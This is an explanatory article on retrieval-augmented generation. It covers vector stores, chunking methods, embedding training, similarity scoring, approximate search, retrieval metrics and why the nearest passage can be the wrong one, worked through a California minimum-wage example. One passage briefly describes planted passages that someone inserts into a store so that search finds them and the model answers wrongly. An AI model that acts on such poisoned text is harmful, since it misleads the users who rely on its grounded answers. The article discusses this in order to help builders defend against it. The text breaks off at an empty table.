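# Retrieval from vector stores for grounding language model answers, and the risk of retrieving the wrong knowledge

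## How a vector store supplies a language model with outside knowledge

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a program finds passages in an outside collection and gives them to a language model with the question it is to answer. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece; chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on such models. The outside collection can be anything from one company's manuals to all of Wikipedia. It usually sits in a vector store, a database that keeps each passage with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the store can find the passages closest to a question by comparing numbers. RAG is meant to ground the answer in these passages, which a reader can open and check.

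Models need outside text because training fixes what they know. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field, name a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as things a model cannot answer questions about. Its owner could train it further on the missing documents, but that requires access to the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, which many commercial developers do not share. Further training also costs more as the amount of text grows, and it can damage abilities the model already had. Answers that a model gives from its training alone, called closed-book answers, are also hard to check because the model cannot point to a source, and an invented figure looks just like a correct one.

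The operator of a system with a vector store can add a private document or replace an old one, and the model can use the new text in its next answer without further training.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a text-generating model to an index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and trained the generator together with the part that encodes the question. Most builders now skip the joint training and put the retrieved passages into the prompt of an already trained language model, which is the text the model receives before it answers.

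### One question, from the user to the answer

A vector store might hold the minimum wages of the US states by year, and a user might ask what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015. This example comes from Wang, Chu and colleagues' (2026) *MisleadQA*, a test set for misleading passages. They built many of its questions from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's yearly minimum-wage series, one of which covers California from 1968 to 2026.

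The right answer is $9.00 an hour. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *History of California Minimum Wage* lists increases to $9.00 on 1 July 2014 and to $10.00 on 1 January 2016. *State Minimum Wages* (Bradley, 2015), an overview for the US Congress, gives the same two figures. Its rates come from the US Department of Labor, as do the Federal Reserve's series.

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into passages, an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the store saves the list beside the text. Hosted services do this for the customer. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, a vector store automatically cuts, embeds and indexes a file when it arrives.

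When the question comes in, the steps are these:

1. The same embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers.
2. The store compares that list with the saved ones and returns the nearest passages, say five.
3. The program assembles a prompt from an instruction (for instance, to answer only from the passages and to name the one used), the five passages with their numbers, and the question.
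4. The model writes its answer, $9.00 an hour, and names the passage that supports it.
5. The user can open that passage and compare.

At step 4 the model has no access to the store and works only from its training and the passages that step 3 gave it. If the $9.00 passage was not among the first five, no later step will retrieve it. Five is modest compared with the default for file search in OpenAI's Assistants interface, which is up to 20 passages of 800 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is up to 16,000 tokens of retrieved text for one question.

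The official California table has no row for 1 January 2015, so a reader has to work out that the July 2014 rate still applied on that day. The row for 1 January 2016 matches the day and month in the question but gives the wrong wage.

### A fixed pipeline or a search tool

The five steps above form a pipeline whose order the builder fixes in advance. The system searches once for every question and adds the results to the prompt whether or not they are useful. Tang and colleagues consider this the right default when questions are simple and the collection is well indexed. However, if the search words are badly chosen, the system does not search again, and the model cannot retrieve more.

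Alternatively, a builder can offer the search to the model as a tool, a function that it can call while it works on an answer. The model then writes the search text itself, reads the results and may search again. OpenAI, Google and the German company Aleph Alpha all sell search over a customer's files in this form. Aleph Alpha's *File Search* documentation states that one turn of a conversation may involve a single search, several, or none. The same supplier often supports both designs. For example, OpenAI's *Using file search tool in the Responses API* first queries the store directly, which would let the program pass the results to the model, and then gives the model the search tool instead.

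A user might ask how much California's minimum wage rose between 1 January 2015 and 1 January 2016. A pipeline searches once with the whole question and may retrieve only the 2016 rate. A model with a search tool can search for each date separately and try other words if a rate is missing. But it can also answer without searching, and the answer may be correct, but users will wrongly believe it is based on retrieved text. Citations help users notice this. Aleph Alpha's appear only when the model has used retrieved passages, so an answer without them is worth checking.

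Tang and colleagues separate the designs by whether the designer controls the search in advance or the model controls it as it goes along. A pipeline may therefore search repeatedly, so long as its builder wrote the loops. In practice, one design is often nested inside the other. Once a model calls OpenAI's Assistants file search, the tool follows its own routine. It rewrites the question, splits a complicated one into parallel searches, runs these by keyword as well as by embedding, and reorders the results. Each extra search takes time and money, which is a reason to keep the pipeline for simple questions.

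### How retrieved knowledge can be wrong

Either design can give the model the wrong text. The table lists what the store might hold when the user asks about California on 1 January 2015. The rates in the first six rows are real, and the last two rows are invented.

| Passage | Rate in it | What it is for this question |
|---|---|---|
| California, 1 January 2015 | $9.00 | Right |
| California, from 1 July 2014 | $9.00 | Right, since the rate still applied |
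| California, 1 January 2016 | $10.00 | Out-of-scope (date) |
| "California's minimum wage is $8.00", from 2013 | $8.00 | Out-of-scope (outdated) |
| City of Berkeley, from 1 October 2014 | $10.00 | Out-of-scope (place) |
| Retailers with yearly sales of $500,000 or more fall under the federal wage law | None | Off-topic |
| California, 1 January 2015 | $10.00 | False |
| A page that repeats the user's question word for word and answers it with $12.00 | $12.00 | Planted |

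Sometimes the retrieved passages do not contain the answer. If a user asks for the 2015 rate, the store may begin in 2016, or it may hold the rate in a passage that the search fails to return. The user cannot tell these cases apart, but the builder has to, because the first calls for more documents and the second for a better search. In either case, the system should abstain, that is, tell the user that it lacks the information. Vector search makes this harder because it returns the nearest passages, however distant, unless the builder sets a minimum score, so the model can receive passages even when none contains the answer. In OpenAI's Assistants file search, the default minimum is 0.

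Often that something is an off-topic passage, which has no bearing on the question. The sentence about retailers in the table is about minimum-wage law, so the search may retrieve it, but California's minimum wage can't be inferred from it.

An out-of-scope passage is true, but about a different person, date, place or condition from the one asked about. Wang and colleagues define a scope *s* as the set of details that determine the answer, here California and 1 January 2015, and *v(s)* as the correct value for that scope, here $9.00. A passage's claim has its own scope, *s′*, and a value, *x*. The claim is true if *x = v(s′)* and in scope if *s′ = s*. The passage about 2016 is true, because California's minimum wage was $10.00 then, but it is out of scope because its date is different.

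Outdated text belongs in this category too. The $8.00 sentence was correct from January 2008 until the end of June 2014. It is more likely to mislead than the 2016 passage because it has no date, so a reader can't tell that it is outdated by comparing dates.

Whether a passage is out of scope depends on the question as well as the passage. The Los Angeles Times' *Timeline of minimum wage increases in California* (2016) puts Berkeley's own minimum at $10.00 from 1 October 2014 to 1 October 2015. Somebody who asks what a café in Berkeley had to pay on New Year's Day 2015 needs this figure, while somebody who asks about the state minimum on that date needs $9.00. Users often leave out the detail that would show which figure they need.

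A false passage has the right subject but an untrue value (*s′ = s*, but *x* differs from *v(s)*). Wang and colleagues make theirs by changing only the answer in the right passage, as in the seventh row. The 2016 row and the false row both give $10.00, but they call for different defences. A careful reader can rule out the 2016 passage, which does not contradict the right one, by checking its date against the question. The false passage contradicts the right one, but careful reading cannot expose it if it is retrieved alone. If both are retrieved, the reader needs information from outside the two texts to choose between them, such as which came from the state's own website.

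A planted passage differs from an honest mistake in that someone put it in the store so that the search would find it and the model would answer wrongly. Such a passage is usually false, but a true, outdated figure inserted on purpose would have the same effect. Because its wording is chosen to be close to the questions users are likely to ask, a planted passage is more likely than an honest mistake to reach the prompt.

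### Two measures of a search

A correct answer does not show that the system retrieved the right passage. California, Massachusetts and Rhode Island all had a minimum wage of $9.00 on 1 January 2015, so a system that retrieved the Massachusetts passage and misread it as California's would still give the correct figure. Tang and colleagues add that a check of final answers cannot show whether the search missed the evidence or the model received it and ignored it. Builders therefore score the search separately, which requires someone to first mark the passages in the store that are relevant to each test question.

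Recall@k is the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first k results:

recall@k = (relevant passages among the first k results) ÷ (relevant passages in the store)

Suppose the store holds the two right passages from the table and the search returns this order:

1. California, 1 January 2016
2. California, 1 January 2015 (relevant)
3. City of Berkeley, from 1 October 2014
4. Oregon, 1 January 2015
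5. California, from 1 July 2014 (relevant)

Recall@1 is 0 ÷ 2 = 0, recall@3 is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, and recall@5 is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. The order within the first k doesn't affect recall@k, so recall@5 would still be 1 if the two right passages were ranked first and second.

The other measure, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), does take account of order. Each relevant passage among the first ten results earns a credit of 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 at the top, 0.63 in second place and 0.39 in fifth. The sum of the credits is the DCG. Dividing it by the DCG of the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. For the list above, assuming that no other relevant passage exists:

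- DCG = 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02
- best possible DCG, with the two right passages in first and second place = 1 + 0.63 = 1.63
- nDCG@10 = 1.02 ÷ 1.63 = 0.62

Some test collections grade relevance, giving 2 to a passage that fully answers the question and 1 to a passage that only helps. The grade then replaces the 1 in the credit calculation.

Neither measure depends on which irrelevant passages are retrieved. If the false passage or the sentence about retailers came first instead of the 2016 rate, recall@5 would still be 1 and nDCG@10 would still be 0.62, although the danger to the answer would be quite different. It matters just as much which passages are marked relevant. An assessor who judges by subject might well mark the 2016 passage as relevant, since it is about California's minimum wage. The relevant passages would then be in places 1, 2 and 5, the DCG would be 2.02 against a best possible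 2.13, and the nDCG@10 of the same list would rise from 0.62 to 0.95.

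## Splitting, embedding and searching the documents

Splitting documents into passages is called chunking, and the passages are called chunks. After the chunks are embedded, the store usually builds an index, which lets it find the embeddings closest to a query without comparing the query with every one.

### Where to cut

Operators split documents partly because embedding models can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) reports a limit of 512 tokens for older models and 8,192 for a newer family. An embedding is also a single list of numbers with limited room for detail, so a long text loses more detail than a short one. Kartal, Kose and colleagues (2025), in *RAGSmith*, give 200 to 512 tokens as the typical passage length. Longer passages are more likely to contain the answer, but they are less focused and include more distracting text.

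The simplest method splits a document into windows of *W* tokens, regardless of content. Neighbouring windows usually overlap, so each starts *S* tokens after the previous one and shares *W − S* tokens with it. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) uses windows of 512 tokens with an overlap of 25, so *S* is 487. A document of 10,000 tokens then becomes 21 passages, compared with 20 without overlap.

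Splitting a document can separate a figure from its date. Suppose a state website says, "California raised its minimum wage on 1 January 2016. Some cities set higher rates of their own. The new state rate is $10.00 an hour." If a window ends after the second sentence, the first passage has the date but no rate, and the next opens with a rate but no date or state name. The search may still return that second passage when a user asks about the minimum wage on 1 January 2015, and neither the model nor the user can tell from it that the rate did not yet apply. The AI company Anthropic's post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) gives the example of a sentence from a financial filing which reports that revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter, without naming the company or the quarter.

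Overlap helps if the date and the figure are close together. With an overlap of 25 tokens, any stretch of text up to 25 tokens long is complete in at least one passage. But overlap also stores some text twice. In *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026), overlaps of 32 and 64 tokens increased the amount of text to be embedded by 10–26%. They also lowered recall on English articles by 3.0 and 3.9 points, probably because repeated text took up room among the results. Only the 3.9-point drop was clearly distinguishable from chance, and recall on Chinese articles barely changed.

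Semantic chunking tries to split documents where the subject changes. A program embeds each sentence, compares it with the next and starts a new passage when their similarity falls below a threshold. According to the review *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), this does not consistently beat fixed windows on ordinary documents, because most texts change subject gradually. The clear improvements were mainly on test documents that researchers had made by joining unrelated texts, so the method may suit news digests or meeting notes. It could still split the wage example, since the sentence about cities might be different enough to trigger a cut.

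### Giving a passage its context back

*Late Chunking* (Günther, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that embeds the whole document before splitting it into passages. Many embedding models first compute a list of numbers for every token, each influenced by the surrounding text, and then average these lists into one. Ordinary splitting gives the model one passage at a time. In late chunking, the model processes the entire document, or as much of it as fits, and the program averages the token lists separately for each passage.

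In one example, the second sentence of a Wikipedia article on Berlin begins "Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants". The sentence's similarity to the word "Berlin" was 0.71 when the model embedded it alone and 0.82 with late chunking. For the sentence that begins "The city is also one of the states", the similarity rose from 0.75 to 0.85. Across four test collections and three embedding models, late chunking raised the average nDCG@10 of 256-token windows from 52.2 to 54.0 on a scale of 100.

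The gain is much larger when passages depend on their surroundings, but it can also turn into a loss. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* tests eight tasks in which context should help, two of which remove the document's subject from every passage except the first. Late chunking raised the average nDCG@10 from 52.0 to 61.0, and on one of the altered tasks, about football, from 19.1 to 54.6. On questions about COVID-19, the score fell from 61.7 to 40.0, because those questions shared technical terms with the right passage and the added context weakened the match. Late chunking could also hurt retrieval from a page that lists California's wage year by year, because each passage's embedding would include some information from the other years.

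Anthropic's remedy uses a language model to read the document and write 50 to 100 tokens of context for each passage, such as the company and the quarter. This context is added to the start of the passage before embedding. In Anthropic's own tests, the share of relevant passages missing from the first 20 results fell from 5.7% to 3.7%. The method is slow, though. In *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage*, it took about 1.9 seconds per document, compared with 0.016 seconds for late chunking, but it reached a higher average score, 72.4.

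A program can also put the document's title and section headings in front of each passage, which needs no extra model. For the wage page, that could restore the state and the year.

### What the comparisons found

Caspari and colleagues tested eight methods with three embedding models on collections of up to six million documents. The table gives recall@100 in per cent for one of the models, Google's EmbeddingGemma, on two collections of a million documents each.

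| Method | Web pages | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows of 512 tokens | 57.1 | 94.7 |
| Windows that end with a sentence | 56.0 | 94.9 |
| Windows with the document's title in front | 57.3 | 95.0 |
| Windows with a summary of the document in front | 55.6 | 94.7 |
| Windows with context written by a language model | not run (cost) | 94.3 |
| Late chunking | 50.5 | 94.0 |
| Splitting by meaning | 48.0 | 93.5 |
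| Only a summary of each document | 51.8 | 92.9 |

Plain windows are within a point of the best method in both columns. The size of the collection mattered more than most of the methods. With 10,000 web pages instead of a million, plain windows reached 82.7. Adding a summary often scored higher on nDCG@10 than the alternatives, but rarely higher than adding the title, which costs almost nothing. Writing context for 10,000 Wikipedia documents with a hosted language model would have cost roughly $10 to $15.

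However, these scores are for whole documents, so a search succeeds if it returns any passage from the right one. If a page lists the wage for every year, the 2016 row would count as a hit for a question about 2015. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a method keeps dates and figures together.

Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, come closer, since they credit a passage only for the evidence it contains. Using 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 research papers, they compared fixed windows with passages cut at section boundaries marked by a language model. They matched the average lengths so that only the position of the cuts differed. Passages cut at section boundaries, with their headings in front, beat fixed windows with context written by a language model by 0.022 and 0.012 on a variant of nDCG@10. To check that the headings helped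 by more than adding words, they also tried headings from other documents, and the real ones did better by 0.010 and 0.016. Most of the gain came from the position of the cuts. The differences were small but appeared in both collections.

The same experiment gives evidence against picking the most promising sections first and searching only inside them. On the research papers, the first step kept a section containing the evidence for only 17–20% of questions, and the final ranking was worse than with a plain search.

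Other studies report much larger effects, but these depend on what the researchers compared. In *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) tested 36 chunking methods in six subject areas. Pairs of paragraphs reached an nDCG@5 of 0.459 and fixed windows only 0.244, but those windows were just 100 characters long, which may explain much of the gap. In *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), six models came within 5% of their best nDCG@10 with passages of 32 tokens, and quality fell sharply below 16 tokens.

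The best passage length also varies with the question. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) found almost no difference between 64 and 2,048 tokens across all questions combined, but exam-style questions about facts did best with 128 tokens and scientific questions with 2,048. A sensible starting point is therefore passages of a few hundred tokens, cut at section or paragraph ends, with the title and headings in front. Shorter passages are also worth trying if users mostly ask for single figures.

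### How an embedding model learns

An embedding model learns from pairs of questions and passages that answer them. Training goes through the pairs in batches. For each question, the passage from its own pair is the match, and the passages from the other pairs in the batch serve as non-matching examples. Günther and colleagues use a common formula for the error that training tries to reduce. For question *i* in a batch of *n* pairs it is

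loss = −ln [ exp(s(qᵢ, pᵢ) ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(qᵢ, pⱼ) ÷ τ) ]

where *s* is the similarity score of a question and a passage, the sum runs over all *n* passages, and τ is a small number that sets how strongly differences in score count.

In a batch of three with τ = 0.1, if the matching passage scores 0.8 and the others 0.5 and 0.2, the fraction in the brackets is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If one of the other passages scores 0.78 instead, the fraction falls to 0.55 and the loss rises to 0.60. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the match's score and lower the others, with the strongest downward pressure on the close competitor's score.

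The distinctions a model learns therefore depend on the non-matching passages it is trained on. If the other passages in the batch are about football and tax law, a question about California's wage in 2015 teaches the model to recognise wages, but hardly to separate 2015 from 2016. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* addressed a similar problem in late chunking by training with two kinds of non-matching passage, some from other documents and some from the same document as the right one. Training with only one kind gave the worst results. With both, the average nDCG@10 of late chunking rose from 61.0 to 75.6. The score on COVID-19 questions recovered from 40.0 to 56.0, still below the 61.7 of the same model without late chunking.

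### Scoring a passage against the question

The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, seen as arrows from the same starting point:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here *q · p* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and *‖q‖* is the length of the arrow *q*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

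Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses invented vectors with three. The vectors all have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing. The question, about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1 January 2016 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
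| California, 1 January 2015 | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 | 0.936 |
| An unrelated passage | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |

The 2016 passage ranks first, although it gives the wage for the wrong year. A minimum score of 0.6 would remove the unrelated passage, but no minimum can remove the 2016 passage without also removing the right one. A minimum of 0.95 would leave only the 2016 passage. If the system retrieves two results, the prompt contains both wages and the model can compare their dates. Keyword search or a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each passage together, may correct the order.

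### Searching without comparing everything

A store with a few thousand passages can compare the question with every one. For example, a row for each state and year from 1968 to 2026 would come to about 3,000 passages. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) found this full scan faster than an index until a collection holds a few thousand vectors. With millions of passages, a full scan is too slow, so most stores use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which compares the question with only a small part of the collection and may miss some of the closest passages.

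Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, describe HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) as the most established index of its kind, and the default in PostgreSQL, Pinecone, Milvus and Elasticsearch. It links each passage to some of its near neighbours and arranges the passages in layers. The bottom layer holds all of them, and each higher layer holds a smaller random selection with longer links. A search works as follows:

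1. It starts at one passage in the top layer and compares the question with that passage's linked neighbours.
2. It moves to the closest neighbour and repeats this until no neighbour is closer than the current passage.
3. It goes down one layer and continues from there.
4. On the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best candidates so far, explores their links, and finally returns the top few from the list.

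A search can miss the nearest passage when every path to it leads through passages farther from the query than those already on the list. A longer list makes this less likely but slows the search. The builder sets the list's length with a parameter usually called efSearch.

Researchers measure the misses by the share of the *k* truly nearest passages that the index returned, whether or not those passages are relevant, and they call this share recall@k too. In *SweepANN* (2026), a study of search in drug-discovery data, doubling the candidate list from 256 to 512 raised this share from 93.3% to 97.2% and slightly more than doubled the search time. The index stored its vectors in compressed form, and its best setting reached 99.0%. On a million image vectors, Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis could not get HNSW to return 95% of the nearest 100 with any setting they tried.

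For short result lists, the quality lost by using approximate search can be negligible. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) compared HNSW with exact search on 50 questions and found that HNSW took about 26% less retrieval time, with no measurable loss of quality in the first 10 or 20 results. Storing each number in the vectors in 8 bits instead of 32 reduced quality by 8–18% and saved almost no further time.

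But averages can hide bad cases. According to *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025), about 1,800 questions on one standard collection got nearly perfect results with a short list, while many others fell well below the average. Lengthening the list for every question wastes time on those that already do well with a short one.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis argue that the misses matter little because the index usually returns something almost as close. They gave a small language model ten passages per question and replaced up to six of them with the next nearest ones. Answer quality hardly changed across five collections. But the collections held at most 79,000 passages, and two of the three quality measures compare the wording of answers, so "$10.00 an hour" would score almost as well as "$9.00 an hour". In the wage example, the next nearest passage may be for the wrong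 year, so a builder should compare the index with an exact search on real questions about exact figures.

### Errors that raise no alarm

A vector store normally rejects an embedding of the wrong length, but it can't check whether the numbers in an embedding of the right length make sense, so several mistakes produce no error message.

One mistake is to embed the documents with one model and the questions with another, for instance after an upgrade that covered only the questions. Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *From Topology to Retrieval*, compared embeddings from 27 models and found that their geometry clusters by model family. Several of these models, from different families, produce embeddings of the same length, 1,024 numbers, so a store would accept a mixture. They did not test mixtures, but nothing in training makes two models put the same text in the same place. The search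 results look random, and relevant and irrelevant passages get similar scores. If the operator has re-embedded only some of the documents, the rest may stop appearing, which is harder to notice. An operator can check for a mismatch by embedding a stored passage again with the model now used for questions and comparing the two embeddings, which should be almost identical. Some models add one instruction to questions and another to documents, so the check must use the document instruction.

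Using a mismatched distance measure is another mistake. Some stores can rank by the plain product *q · p*, without dividing by the lengths. This gives the same result as the cosine for vectors of length 1. But suppose the unrelated passage in the example had the vector (0, 3, 4), which is five times as long as its original vector and points in the same direction. Its cosine with the question would still be 0.48, but its plain product would be 2.4, and it would rank first. Typical signs of this mistake are scores above 1 and a few passages that turn up for all kinds of questions. A program can also confuse similarity with distance, which is often defined as 1 minus the cosine. The distances in the example are 0.04, 0.064 and 0.52, so a program that expects the highest number to be best would put the unrelated passage first.

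Old passages stay in the store when an update adds new ones without deleting those they replace. This mistake is easy to make with fixed windows, because one new sentence near the top of a page shifts every later cut and changes most of the passages. In *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions*, revising an English article required re-embedding the equivalent of 57% of its text on average with fixed windows, and 38% when the cuts followed paragraphs. If the store still holds "California's minimum wage is $8.00" after the state has changed its page, users will sometimes get $8.00 and sometimes the current rate. To check for old passages, an operator can search the store for a sentence that the page no longer contains, or compare the number of passages stored for a document with the number that a fresh split produces. It is safer to delete all of a document's old passages whenever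 it changes.

A store contains duplicates when the collection holds the same page twice, perhaps as a web page and as a PDF, and overlapping windows also repeat text. In the example, five copies of the 2016 passage would each score 0.96 and fill all five places, leaving the 2015 passage sixth at 0.936. Removing the repeats from those five results would leave only the 2016 passage, which is the wrong one, so the program should remove duplicates from the store or keep reading down the list until it has five different passages.

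## Why the nearest passage can be the wrong one

A store with a single embedding model, the right distance measure and no duplicates can still rank the wrong passage first. In training, an embedding model can usually pick out the matching passage by its similar subject and wording, so its score measures how similar two texts are. A passage can be very similar to a question without answering it. The passage about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2016 has the same state, subject, day and month as the question about 2015. If that passage is a full sentence and the 2015 rate is in a bare table row, the similar phrasing can outweigh the one digit that differs and put the 2016 passage first, as in the vector example.

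### Dates, numbers, negation and names

Recent tests show that embeddings can blur details such as dates. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) describes standard search models as ranking mainly by meaning, and tests ways of training them to respect dates, such as using passages from the wrong period as non-matching examples. *TEMPS* (2026) adds a separate time score to the ordinary similarity score. This raised the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 ÷ the rank of the first relevant passage) for every embedding model on every test collection, which suggests that ordinary embeddings don't reflect dates well. On one collection, the best weighting relied mostly on the time score, which improved the top of the ranking but made the first five results worse as a set.

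Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on a search task in which guessing would succeed half the time, and they averaged 54%. They did best on decimals such as 0.5, with 62%, and no better than guessing on four-digit integers. Years have four digits too, but models may handle them differently because dates are common in training texts.

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) suggests why the nearest passage can be the wrong one. In 19 of the 24 models it tested, the similarity of two embedded numbers followed the characters and tokens they are written with more closely than their size. By written form, 2015 is as close to 2005 as to 2016, since each differs from it in one digit.

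A negation changes a sentence's meaning but few of its words. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) took an existing test, added documents edited to support the opposite of a claim, and scored how much of the relevant information the first 20 results covered. It compared two embedding models with BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, which scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. On a variant of the ranking score nDCG, BM25 fell by 0.083 on average and the embedding models by 0.140 to 0.146. On the share of subtopics found, all three lost 21% to 24% of their score, so keyword search is only somewhat safer here.

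Builders can test for this weakness with their own documents. The NevIR test, used in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), pairs contrasting questions that have different right documents. One question might ask which employers must pay the state minimum wage, and the other which are exempt. A model passes a pair only if it ranks the right document above the other for both questions, so random guessing passes a quarter of the time.

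Names cause a different kind of error, because researchers often give unrelated systems the same name. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested whether a search could find the right paper from a shared name and some context. The table shows how often the search ranked the right paper first.

| Search method | All papers | Only papers with exactly that name |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 59.4% | 70.6% |
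| E5 (embedding model) | 46.6% | 72.8% |
| MiniLM (smaller embedding model) | 24.4% | 74.0% |

When all the candidates had the right name, the embedding models used the context slightly better than BM25 did, but they had trouble finding the papers with that name. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* attributes such failures to the limited capacity of embeddings, which lose exact words.

### Growing collections

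Each passage added to a store may resemble a question more than the right passage does. Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, noticed this problem in a Wyoming Department of Transportation chatbot and then measured it. They took 32 questions, kept the 16 documents that answer them in the store, and added other department documents at random. The share of the first ten passages that came from the right document fell from 76% with 54 documents in the store to 28% with 1,128, and recall@10 for the right documents fell from 0.975 to 0.750.

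The problem was worst for small categories. The department's crash reports made up 2% of its documents but 35% of its passages. For questions about the much smaller design manuals, 53% of the results came from other categories, compared with 10% for the larger construction manuals. The researchers found that small categories also tended to fare worse in six other states' transport departments.

Results from other tests differ on how much retrieval worsens as the collection grows. *As We May Search* (2026) found that embedding search lost only 8% of its nDCG@10 when a collection of web passages grew from 1,000 to 100,000, and it stayed ahead of BM25 throughout. *Aethel* (2026) tested 20 financial questions that each needed several passages. As the store grew from 100 to 4,123 passages, the hit rate of embedding search in the first five results fell from 0.840 to 0.450, while BM25's fell only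 from 0.800 to 0.700. In *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (2026), where the collection grew to 326 million tokens, the best embedding model's main score fell from 0.930 to 0.682, but BM25 fell much further.

The similarity of the added passages probably explains much of the difference. General web pages cover many subjects, so few of them closely match any one question, while financial reports repeat the same phrases for every company and quarter. *RARE* (2026) supports this explanation. On general Wikipedia articles, an OpenAI embedding model led BM25 by 28.2 points on a measure of the evidence found in the first ten results, but it led by only 7.8 points on financial documents and 12.1 on legal ones.

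Retrieval gets worse as the store grows, but training the embedding model on the subject reduces the decline. *FormBench* (2026) searched patents for chemical formulations and increased the number of competing passages from about 23,000 to 749,000. The nDCG@10 of OpenAI's large embedding model fell from 0.497 to 0.235, while that of Qwen3, an open model the researchers had fine-tuned on this kind of text, fell from 0.746 to 0.512. Results from a pilot on a few hundred documents are therefore a poor guide to how well retrieval will work in a store of a few hundred thousand, especially if the documents are much alike.

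### A limit on what embeddings can separate

Better training might remove the errors described so far, but *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) argues that some errors would remain however good the training is. The argument below follows the paper's March 2026 revision.

Suppose a store holds *n* passages and each question has *k* relevant ones. A search succeeds if the question's vector scores those *k* passages above all the others. Different questions need different sets of passages, and there are C(n,k) ways to choose *k* passages from *n*. With three passages and *k* = 2, there are three possible sets. Weller and colleagues ask how many numbers an embedding needs (its dimension *d*) for every possible set to be the result of some question.

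They also require a margin γ: each relevant passage must score at least 2γ above each irrelevant one. Without it, a tiny rounding error could change the result. If all vectors have length 1, the dimension must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n,k) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof counts how many question vectors fit into the space:

1. Take two different sets of *k* passages, *S* and *T*. Then *S* contains a passage *i* that is not in *T*, and *T* contains a passage *j* that is not in *S*.
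2. The question vector for *S* scores *i* at least 2γ above *j*, and the question vector for *T* scores *j* at least 2γ above *i*. Adding the two inequalities gives (u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ, where *u* stands for question vectors and *v* for passage vectors.
3. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so v_i − v_j has a length of at most 2. The two question vectors must therefore be at least 2γ apart.
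4. Draw a ball of radius γ around every question vector. The balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ.
5. In *d* dimensions the volume of a ball grows with the *d*-th power of its radius. The large ball therefore has room for at most ((1 + γ) ÷ γ)^d = (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones. There must be one for each set, so C(n,k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

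For a million passages and γ = 0.1, the bound is 52 dimensions for *k* = 10, 425 for *k* = 100 and 3,296 for *k* = 1,000. Increasing the collection to ten million passages raises the bound for *k* = 10 only from 52 to 61. Most embeddings have between a few hundred and 4,096 dimensions, so the bound matters mainly for questions with hundreds of relevant passages.

These are minimum values, and Weller and colleagues tested how many more dimensions are needed in practice. Instead of using a language model to produce the vectors, they let an optimiser adjust the vectors of passages and questions directly, using the right answers. This is an easier task than any real embedding model faces. For *k* = 2, they added passages until the optimiser could no longer get every pair right. This happened at 10 passages with 4 dimensions, 120 passages with 20 dimensions and 626 passages with 45 dimensions.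 For 100 passages the minimum is 4 dimensions, but the optimiser needed 19.

A curve fitted to these results gives a breaking point of about 4 million passages for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. Since the experiment stopped at 45 dimensions, both figures are extrapolated far beyond the data.

### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a collection called LIMIT to test whether real models run into such limits. Each document lists things an invented person likes, and each question asks who likes a particular thing, for example "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Exactly two documents answer each question. The 1,000 questions use nearly all possible pairs of 46 documents, and the full version adds almost 50,000 documents that answer none of the questions. The table gives each model's recall, in per cent, at its full dimension.

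| Model | Dimension | Recall@2, 46 documents | Recall@2, 50,000 documents | Recall@100, 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
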